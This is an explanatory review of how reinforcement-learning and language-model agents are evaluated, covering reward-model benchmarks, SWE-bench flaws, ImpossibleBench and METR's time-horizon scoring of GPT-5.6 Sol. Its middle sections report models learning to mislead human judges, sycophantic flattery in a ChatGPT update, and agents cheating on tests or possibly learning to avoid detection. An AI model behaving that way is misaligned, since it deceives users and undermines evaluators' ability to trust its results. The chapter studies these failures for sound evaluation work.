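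The researchers also tried the methods on a real four-legged robot. It had to follow a person without bumping into them, and the new preference was for it to stay on one side. In 20 runs with each method, it completed the task 13 times with FLoRA, 15 times with a rival called SURF and only twice with the ordinary update. It nearly collided with something in 2 of the FLoRA runs and 8 of the SURF runs. SURF had a slightly higher success rate, but most people walking beside the robot would presumably choose FLoRA because it had fewer near-collisions.

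A scripted teacher supplied the preferences in all these experiments, with an error rate of about 10% in simulation. Marta and colleagues report seeing no difference on the real robots when they answered the questions themselves. They had written the style rewards, so we would expect their answers to agree with the scripted teacher's.

### A reward that omits the servers people care about

In the studies so far, the original reward measured something people might still want. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) deliberately left part of the goal out of the reward in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. Their agents defend a simulated network of 16 computers. An agent loses reward when an attacker takes over a machine or when the agent takes one offline to restore it, and it loses the most when the attacker disrupts a service. The reward doesn't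 account for three servers that handle logins, a database and the website. An operator adapts the agent by telling it to protect these servers, for example by keeping their data confidential.

The researchers report three numbers. Task reward is the original return, which is at best 0. The alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent's action serves the operator's priority. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the three servers. The table gives results for confidentiality, against an attacker that targets the servers.

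| Defender | Task reward | Alignment | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the task reward | −588 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Steered at α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Steered at α = 1 | −3,648 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Steered only after an attack on those servers | −970 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for protecting them | −723 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The agent trained on the task reward earned far more of it than a defender that only watched, but the three servers suffered as much damage with the trained agent as with the passive one. Further training on that reward, however long, would not have exposed the problem.

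The alignment score has a different fault, which is that it measures the agent's actions and not their results. Going from half to full steering almost doubled the score but reduced damage only from 0.29 to 0.27, and the fully steered agent earned less task reward than the defender that did nothing. The steering method also chooses actions by how well they serve the operator's priority, so a fully steered agent is almost certain to score 1. When the priority was to keep all three servers available, the fully steered agent scored 1.00 with damage of 0.09. The retrained agent scored only 0.89 but protected the servers better, with damage of 0.01, and earned more task reward.

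How much return an agent loses by adapting depends on the test. Against an attacker that never targeted the three servers, the agent that steered only when those servers came under attack had a return of −731, almost the same as the unadapted agent's −729. A researcher who tested only against that attacker would conclude that adaptation does not reduce return.

Retraining failed on larger networks, although it looks like the best method in the table. With 46 computers and availability as the priority, the retrained agent took suitable actions on only 6% of steps, and damage was 0.48. Its task reward was −2,974, far higher than the fully steered agent's −29,726. The retrained agent would have seemed the safer choice if judged by the original return, even though it had mostly failed to adapt.

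### When the preference helps with the task

Adapting an agent to someone's preferences doesn't always lower its return. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of paths taken by a simulated vehicle driving to a goal around obstacles. Annotators chose the better of two paths with the same start, goal and obstacles, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons, then trained the vehicle on the task reward plus 0.2 times the learned reward.

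The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, and the average path became slightly shorter. The study was small, with only four test layouts, but the result makes sense because people preferred paths that kept clear of obstacles, and a vehicle on such a path crashes less often. The task reward already penalised collisions and driving too close, so the human judgements mostly gave the agent better guidance towards a goal it already had, much as the contractors' choices did in Enduro.

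This is the reverse of the HalfCheetah result for preference A, because the preferences relate to the task differently. Comparisons between two ways of reaching the same goal will often favour the more competent one, but there is no reason to expect a preference that changes the goal to agree with the old reward.

### Agents that take a reward as an instruction

Some pretrained agents have no single original reward. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid trained without a task. A user can then give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and it responds without further training.

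This works because the model predicts what an agent will do separately from how much reward that earns. For each of its many policies, the model learns to estimate how often the humanoid will later be in each situation. These visit counts give the expected return under any reward function. Given a new reward, the model takes a sample of situations, represents each as a list of numbers, multiplies each list by the reward for that situation, and averages the results. The average identifies one policy, which should earn a high return under that reward. In theory the method can find the best policy for any reward, but only if the lists can be unlimited in length and the data cover every situation.

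Pretraining also aims to make the humanoid move like a person. Many ways of earning a reward look nothing like human movement, so Tirinzoni and colleagues added a term that favours policies whose poses resemble recordings of real people, and they set its weight by hand. A larger weight should make the movement more human, possibly at the expense of return.

They report that the agent is competitive with methods trained for each task separately and describe its behaviour as human-like. Return can support the first claim but not the second, because a user's reward for, say, running forward doesn't measure whether the movement looks human. If an agent trained only for that task earns 5% more by flailing its arms, it will score higher, and only someone who watches both agents will notice that it moves less like a human.

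### Choosing between the old reward and the new one

Researchers who have both rewards have little reason to report only one, and each is suited to different questions.

| Question | Reward | Compare the adapted agent with |
|---|---|---|
| Can it still do the original task? | Old | The same agent before adaptation |
| Has it moved towards the new preference? | New | The same agent before adaptation |
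| How much further could it have moved? | New | An agent trained directly on the new reward |
| Does it trade one goal for the other efficiently? | Both, kept separate | Other adapted agents |

The old reward shows whether adaptation did harm only if somebody still wants the original task done. A large fall in the old return means failure for the robot that follows a person, but for preference A it means the agent adapted to the new weights as intended.

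A low return under the old reward can also leave it unclear whether the agent has lost the ability to run or has only stopped running. One way to find out would be to retrain it on the old reward and use the transfer measures described earlier to measure how much practice it needs to recover. An agent that had only changed its goal should recover much faster than one that had to relearn how to run.

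The new reward is harder to obtain. Liu et al. and Marta et al. could compute it because they had written it themselves. With a real person, the researcher usually has only a reward model learned from that person's choices, and the agent has been trained to score well on that model. As with the proxies that Gao et al. studied, a high score may reflect the model's errors as much as the person's wishes. It would be more informative to show the person new runs from the agent before and after adaptation, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer.

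## What do test scores and rater approval show about language-model agents?

Because a language model's first training uses no task reward, developers choose the rewards later, when they turn the model into an assistant or a coding agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows OpenAI's written rules, and is liked by users. Their weights shape the final behaviour, much as they did in the game of pits and stars.

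The most important signals for language-model agents are approval and automatic checks. Approval comes from users' ratings or from a reward model trained on people's choices. Automatic checks include unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Developers use both signals in training and to score the finished agent. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by users' votes, and coding benchmarks report the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes the tests.

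### Choosing a reward model

To train a chatbot that people will like, a developer first has to choose a reward model. Training a chatbot with every candidate would cost too much, so developers usually check how well each candidate agrees with human choices on a fixed set of comparisons. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether these checks predict which of the trained chatbots people prefer.

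The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. It also contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check.

Frick and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with a small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with nine reward models. They then trained nine versions of the chatbot, one per reward model, to favour the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over another picked at random. They put these versions on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside some untouched models, and converted 12,190 votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula.

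The best predictor of a version's rating was its reward model's accuracy, meaning how often the model had scored the winning answer higher in individual votes. The benchmark's correlation with the final ratings was 0.77. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots was almost uncorrelated with the ratings, and scores on an older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with them.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives figures that show how this can happen. The agreement figures in the table cover only hard prompts.

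| Reward model | Agreement with single votes | Correlation with people's ranking of 20 chatbots | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| None (the original chatbot) | – | – | 1178 |

The Skywork model ranked the 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, but it was the worst of all the reward models at predicting single votes, and training on its choices didn't improve the chatbot. Errors on single answers can cancel out over thousands of votes, so a model that often misjudges answers can still rank chatbots accurately. Training uses the individual judgements, so the errors don't cancel out there.

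None of these accuracies is high. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just favours the longer answer, agreed with 59.8% of the same votes. Training also brought only modest gains. The best version was rated 38 points above the original chatbot, which on the usual rating scale means that people would prefer its answers about 55% of the time. Four of the nine versions were rated below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

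The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, which makes the best one look better than it is. When they adjusted the ratings for the style of the answers, accuracy on human votes became a slightly weaker predictor, which suggests that it partly captures a taste for style.

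Their chatbots learned from a fixed set of answers, so they had little chance to exploit a reward model's errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers. Reward models with low benchmark scores led to worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same performance. That study measured performance with automatic tests instead of votes and reported the best point in each run, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation. Benchmarks like these are probably good enough to rule out a bad reward model, but not to choose between two decent ones.

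### More approval without more correct answers

Even if a reward model predicted people's approval perfectly, a chatbot trained on it could learn to give answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

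The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated students in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

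| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on any of them. With the second reading model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, and the programs were harder to read.

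A routine check of the programming reward would not have revealed this. Across programs, the reward correlated with the students' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as two students' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with their judgements at 0.49. By this measure, the two easy tests were a better stand-in for a human judge than true correctness was, and the training exploited that.

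When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models answered correctly more often and misled judges far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, and the judges had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Judges with more time would presumably catch more errors, but ordinary users often spend even less time checking an answer before rating it.

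### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

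Adding user ratings to the main reward can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one, even if the main reward stays the same. In an invented example, the candid answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 1.06 to 0.94. If they have a weight of 0.6, the flattering one wins by 1.18 to 1.12.

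Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as evidence against the update, and it went ahead. The company now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

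This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company published no figures or separate tests of each change, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case is still useful because the approval came from real users rather than a faulty model of them.

It also differs from the study by Wen and colleagues, whose judges would have withdrawn their approval on learning that an answer was wrong. A flattering answer may contain no errors. Someone can enjoy being agreed with today and still object to an assistant that agrees with everything she says for a year. A thumbs-up rates one answer at a time, so it is a poor guide to that preference, just as separate scores for each dinner were a poor guide to the diner's preference for variety. Averaging the ratings is also a problem because it lets the majority decide for everyone. In *Sycophancy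 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI concedes that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Automatic checks seem to avoid these problems, since flattery can't affect whether code passes a unit test. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

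METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked whether the people who run such projects would accept the agents' work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. They didn't know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had adopted all 47.

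METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as unreliable when judging agents' work as when judging people's. That seems reasonable, though some maintainers may have recognised the human fixes and judged them less strictly.

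The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which a user who only wants the bug fixed might not mind. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem, which anyone would count as failure. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. Newer models may also do better.

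METR found some sign that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. But counting only the models that led the field at release shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for a widening gap is very weak.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Most of the code that METR's maintainers turned down was probably an honest attempt. But an agent can also pass by getting around the task, and an ordinary score counts that as a success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Agents were instructed to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test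 was wrong. A correct solution fails the altered tests, so every pass violates the instructions.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated to pass 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when a single expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, which are simpler, when a single expected result was wrong. Stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

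The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, its cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser instruction to 1% under the strictest. Scores on the original problems did not differ significantly between instructions, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one wording to another.

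Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also helped. It lowered GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

GPT-5's 76% cheating rate comes from altered SWE-bench tasks, so it does not measure how many of its ordinary SWE-bench successes are fake. Zhong and colleagues let agents read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, while the real benchmark hides its tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in their experiments, but it also made agents worse at the unaltered tasks. The altered tasks were also impossible to pass honestly, so an agent that cheated on them might still solve a fair task properly. The rates show what agents do when the tests conflict with the instructions, which can happen whenever a test suite contains a mistake.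 When the tests also supply the training reward, such mistakes can encourage reward hacking.

### Correct code that fails the tests

A test suite can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

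- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test suite looked for a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description asked for a fix to a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

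These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, where about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated. An honest agent that could solve none of the 82 would score at most about 84%. The best agents had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed. This helps find tests that are too strict, but it would miss tests that are too easy, because an agent passes those.

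Some models solved problems that the auditors thought nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31, apparently helped by material it had seen in training. In its written reasoning on one problem, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly noted that the parameter belonged to a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Passing a flawed problem of this kind is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

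OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, roughly 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or vague descriptions, which can cause correct solutions to fail. Human reviewers also judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

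The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. It could have passed them by guessing what the tests required, by reproducing the original solution from memory, or because the tests checked too little.

We can't assume the two kinds of error cancel out, because some agents benefit more from lenient tests than others. In this invented comparison, tests fail a fifth of each agent's good solutions.

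| Out of 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions a maintainer would accept | 50 | 60 |
| Acceptable solutions that pass | 40 | 48 |
| Unacceptable solutions that pass | 20 | 8 |
| Benchmark score | 60 | 56 |

Agent B does more acceptable work but gets the lower score. Running both agents on more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### One agent with three scores

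When evaluators catch an agent cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

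METR reports its results as a time horizon. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and the horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

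| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the choice between them changes how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus.

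Suppose an agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those five tasks are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. So eight hours is beyond the agent's 50% time horizon under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but within it under the other two.

The time horizon magnifies the difference. If an agent's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, a scoring rule that adds 30 points at every length moves the 50% success point out by three doublings, which makes the horizon eight times as long. Transformer reports that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day, so a horizon of 270 hours is extrapolated far beyond the tasks tested.

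Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants working software made by permitted means, because she would reject work done by cheating. But the resulting score may underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Counting cheating as success measures whether the agent can pass by any means. That could interest someone worried about computer security, but an employer would learn very little from it about programming skill.

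Leaving out the cheated runs makes agents look better than they are if they cheat mostly on tasks that they can't otherwise do, because it removes likely failures. It would be a neutral compromise if agents cheated at random. Leaving out these runs also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which helps to explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

All three figures depend on METR's ability to detect cheating. An undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, which fits the large effect Zhong and colleagues found.

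Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Evaluators could respond by reporting the cheating rate as a separate score, as ImpossibleBench does. But METR warns that a lower rate in future models might not be an improvement. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because overt misbehaviour is easy to catch. If a later model is never caught cheating, it might have stopped, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell which from a pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

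## What can be measured besides return?

A researcher who is unsure what a return means can examine the reward function or the behaviour that earned the return. Examining the reward function can expose a mistake in it before training starts, but can't expose goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the reward is correct. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, for example, had learned from a correct reward. To find that kind of failure, the researcher has to look at what the agent does.

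### Comparing two reward functions

Researchers usually test a reward function by training an agent on it and watching the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward function looks bad in this test if the training algorithm fails, and that a bad one can look good. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a reward model has learned the order A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

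Gleave and colleagues instead measure how far a candidate reward function is from a reference they assume is correct. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores three differences that can't change which policy is best: rescaling, adding a constant to the reward at every step, and safe hints of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The constant is harmless only because EPIC assumes that runs never end.

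EPIC first removes any hints. If m(s) is the average reward for steps out of situation s, and M is the average over all steps, the adjusted reward for a step from s to s′ is

Adjusted reward = reward + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

A hint that raises the score of s lowers the reward for every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels that change. The term γm(s′) cancels the hint's effect on the next situation, s′. The invented example below has two squares, A and B, and γ = 1. The hint adds 6 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 6 for moving back.

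| Step | Reward | Reward with hint | Either one, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −6 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the step from A to B, the calculation is 2 + 0 − 1 − 0.5 without the hint and 8 − 3 − 4 − 0.5 with it.

EPIC then takes a sample of steps, finds the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Scale and added constants don't affect correlation, so this removes the other two differences. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones. In one small grid, two reward functions led to the same best route as long as the agent never slipped, so training an agent there would not have revealed the difference between them. Their EPIC distance was 0.27, because on slippery ground a detour around a cliff would be worthwhile under one but not the other.

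The distance also predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward function would do. In a simulated maze, agents trained on two reward functions with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the reference had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the reference. Agents trained on two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The same distances predicted performance in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Calculating the distance takes little computation. On a simpler task, a full set of comparisons took less than two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds.

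The distance depends on which steps are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the reference everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall. There, it gave more reward than the real goal did. With steps from a randomly moving agent, Mirage had a distance of 0.017, lower than any of the learned functions. With steps from an expert, the distance was practically zero. Yet an agent trained on Mirage got a return of −30.4. Only a mixture of expert and random behaviour visited the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

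Later measures change how the comparison uses steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on steps unlike any in its training data, where the function's values are inaccurate. The proposed replacement, DARD, uses only steps that are possible in the environment, so it requires knowledge of how the environment works. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that contain few of the possible steps. STARC (2024) generalises EPIC and DARD.

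All of these measures normally need a reference reward. That works for a benchmark, which tests whether a method can recover a known reward function, but a designer trying to write down a new goal has no such function to compare with.

### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the reference reward with a person. She ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two rankings agree:

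TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Here are four invented runs of the game of pits and stars. The beginner ranks them by how much danger she sees in them.

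| Run | Beginner's rank | Return if a star is worth 5 | Return if a star is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious route, 6 steps | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Along the edge of a pit, 4 steps | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bold route, two stars, 10 steps | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Bold route, two stars, falls after 10 steps | 4 | −10 | −16 |

Four runs make six pairs. With stars worth 5, the reward function matches her ranking on the three pairs that include the fall and reverses it on the other three, so TAC is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. With stars worth 2, it matches her ranking on four pairs, reverses it on one and ties one, so TAC is (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

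Neither score tests whether the penalty for falling is large enough. The run that falls would come last even without a penalty, because it never earns the 10 points for finishing. To test the penalty, the beginner has to compare risks. TAC allows this because she can also rank a gamble between several trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would rank those three outcomes in the same order as the reward does, so TAC would be 1. They then add a car with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, which ranks it above the parked car, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings now agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so TAC falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This kind of comparison could have exposed the weak crash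 penalties that Knox and colleagues found in published driving research.

TAC takes some of a person's time, though perhaps not much. In the food-and-water game that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. TAC also assumes that the person's ranking reflects what she wants. The two runs in each pair must start from the same situation, or the same mix of situations. Otherwise, a safe hint could change the score.

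### The Lunar Lander study

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether TAC helps people design rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. The weights covered things such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave those clips, and six also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights.

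With TAC, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% without it. Participants with TAC also reported a lighter workload (2.8 against 4.1 on a 1-to-7 scale), but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. In the group without TAC, one participant's agents landed 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never did. If one more participant had done as well, that group's average would have doubled to about 40%.

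In this small sample, TAC was more reliable for rejecting reward functions than for accepting them. The three reward functions that scored below 0.5 all produced agents that never landed on the pad. Of the eight that scored above 0.6, four produced agents that almost always landed and two produced agents that never did, including one with a TAC of 0.68. TAC counts every pair equally, and it can't show whether an algorithm will learn from the reward, or whether it will find behaviour that none of the clips contained.

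### Ranking policies instead of single runs

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairs of trajectories are too coarse to separate a good reward function from a fairly good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) turns the pairs into a longer ranking:

1. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
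2. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to an expert.
3. Shift the first policy towards the valuable actions a little at a time, and save several policies along the way. If the method's assumptions hold, each is better than the one before.
4. Run the saved policies, rank them by return under the candidate reward function, and compare that ranking with the order in which the method produced them.

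The comparison uses a rank correlation, averaged over starting situations. If the candidate's ranking of five policies differs only in the order of two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested five reward functions on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent needs a key to reach its goal. Two of the functions added a bonus for something unrelated to the task, such as visiting a particular square.

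| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| With a safe hint | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| With a small unrelated bonus | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| With a large unrelated bonus | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC failed to detect even the large bonus, but the test was a hard one for it. Every pair compared a run from a good policy with one from a mediocre policy, whereas Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ in kind. A run that pursued the unrelated bonus might have exposed the fault. STARC had the benchmark reward as a reference, but on HalfCheetah it still rated the function with a safe hint as worse than the one with a small bonus. In theory STARC ignores such hints, so a mathematical guarantee may not hold when the metric is estimated from data.

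PPAC needs no reference reward and no reinforcement learning on the candidate. It does require training the series of policies by imitation and running them, but the same series can test any number of candidates. Its strongest assumption is that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who behaves optimally. In ordinary preference data, the preferred trajectory is only the better of two, and both may be poor. Wang and colleagues also warn that the estimates in step 2 are unreliable when data are scarce, and that a high score supports a reward function only in situations the trajectories cover. PPAC could therefore miss a loophole like Mirage as well.

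### People as judges of finished agents

For some goals, nobody has a convincing reward function. The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, used four such tasks in the video game Minecraft, including finding a cave and building a house that suits the village around it. Entrants got a short written description of each task and no reward function. People watched recordings of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. The organisers converted these choices into ratings.

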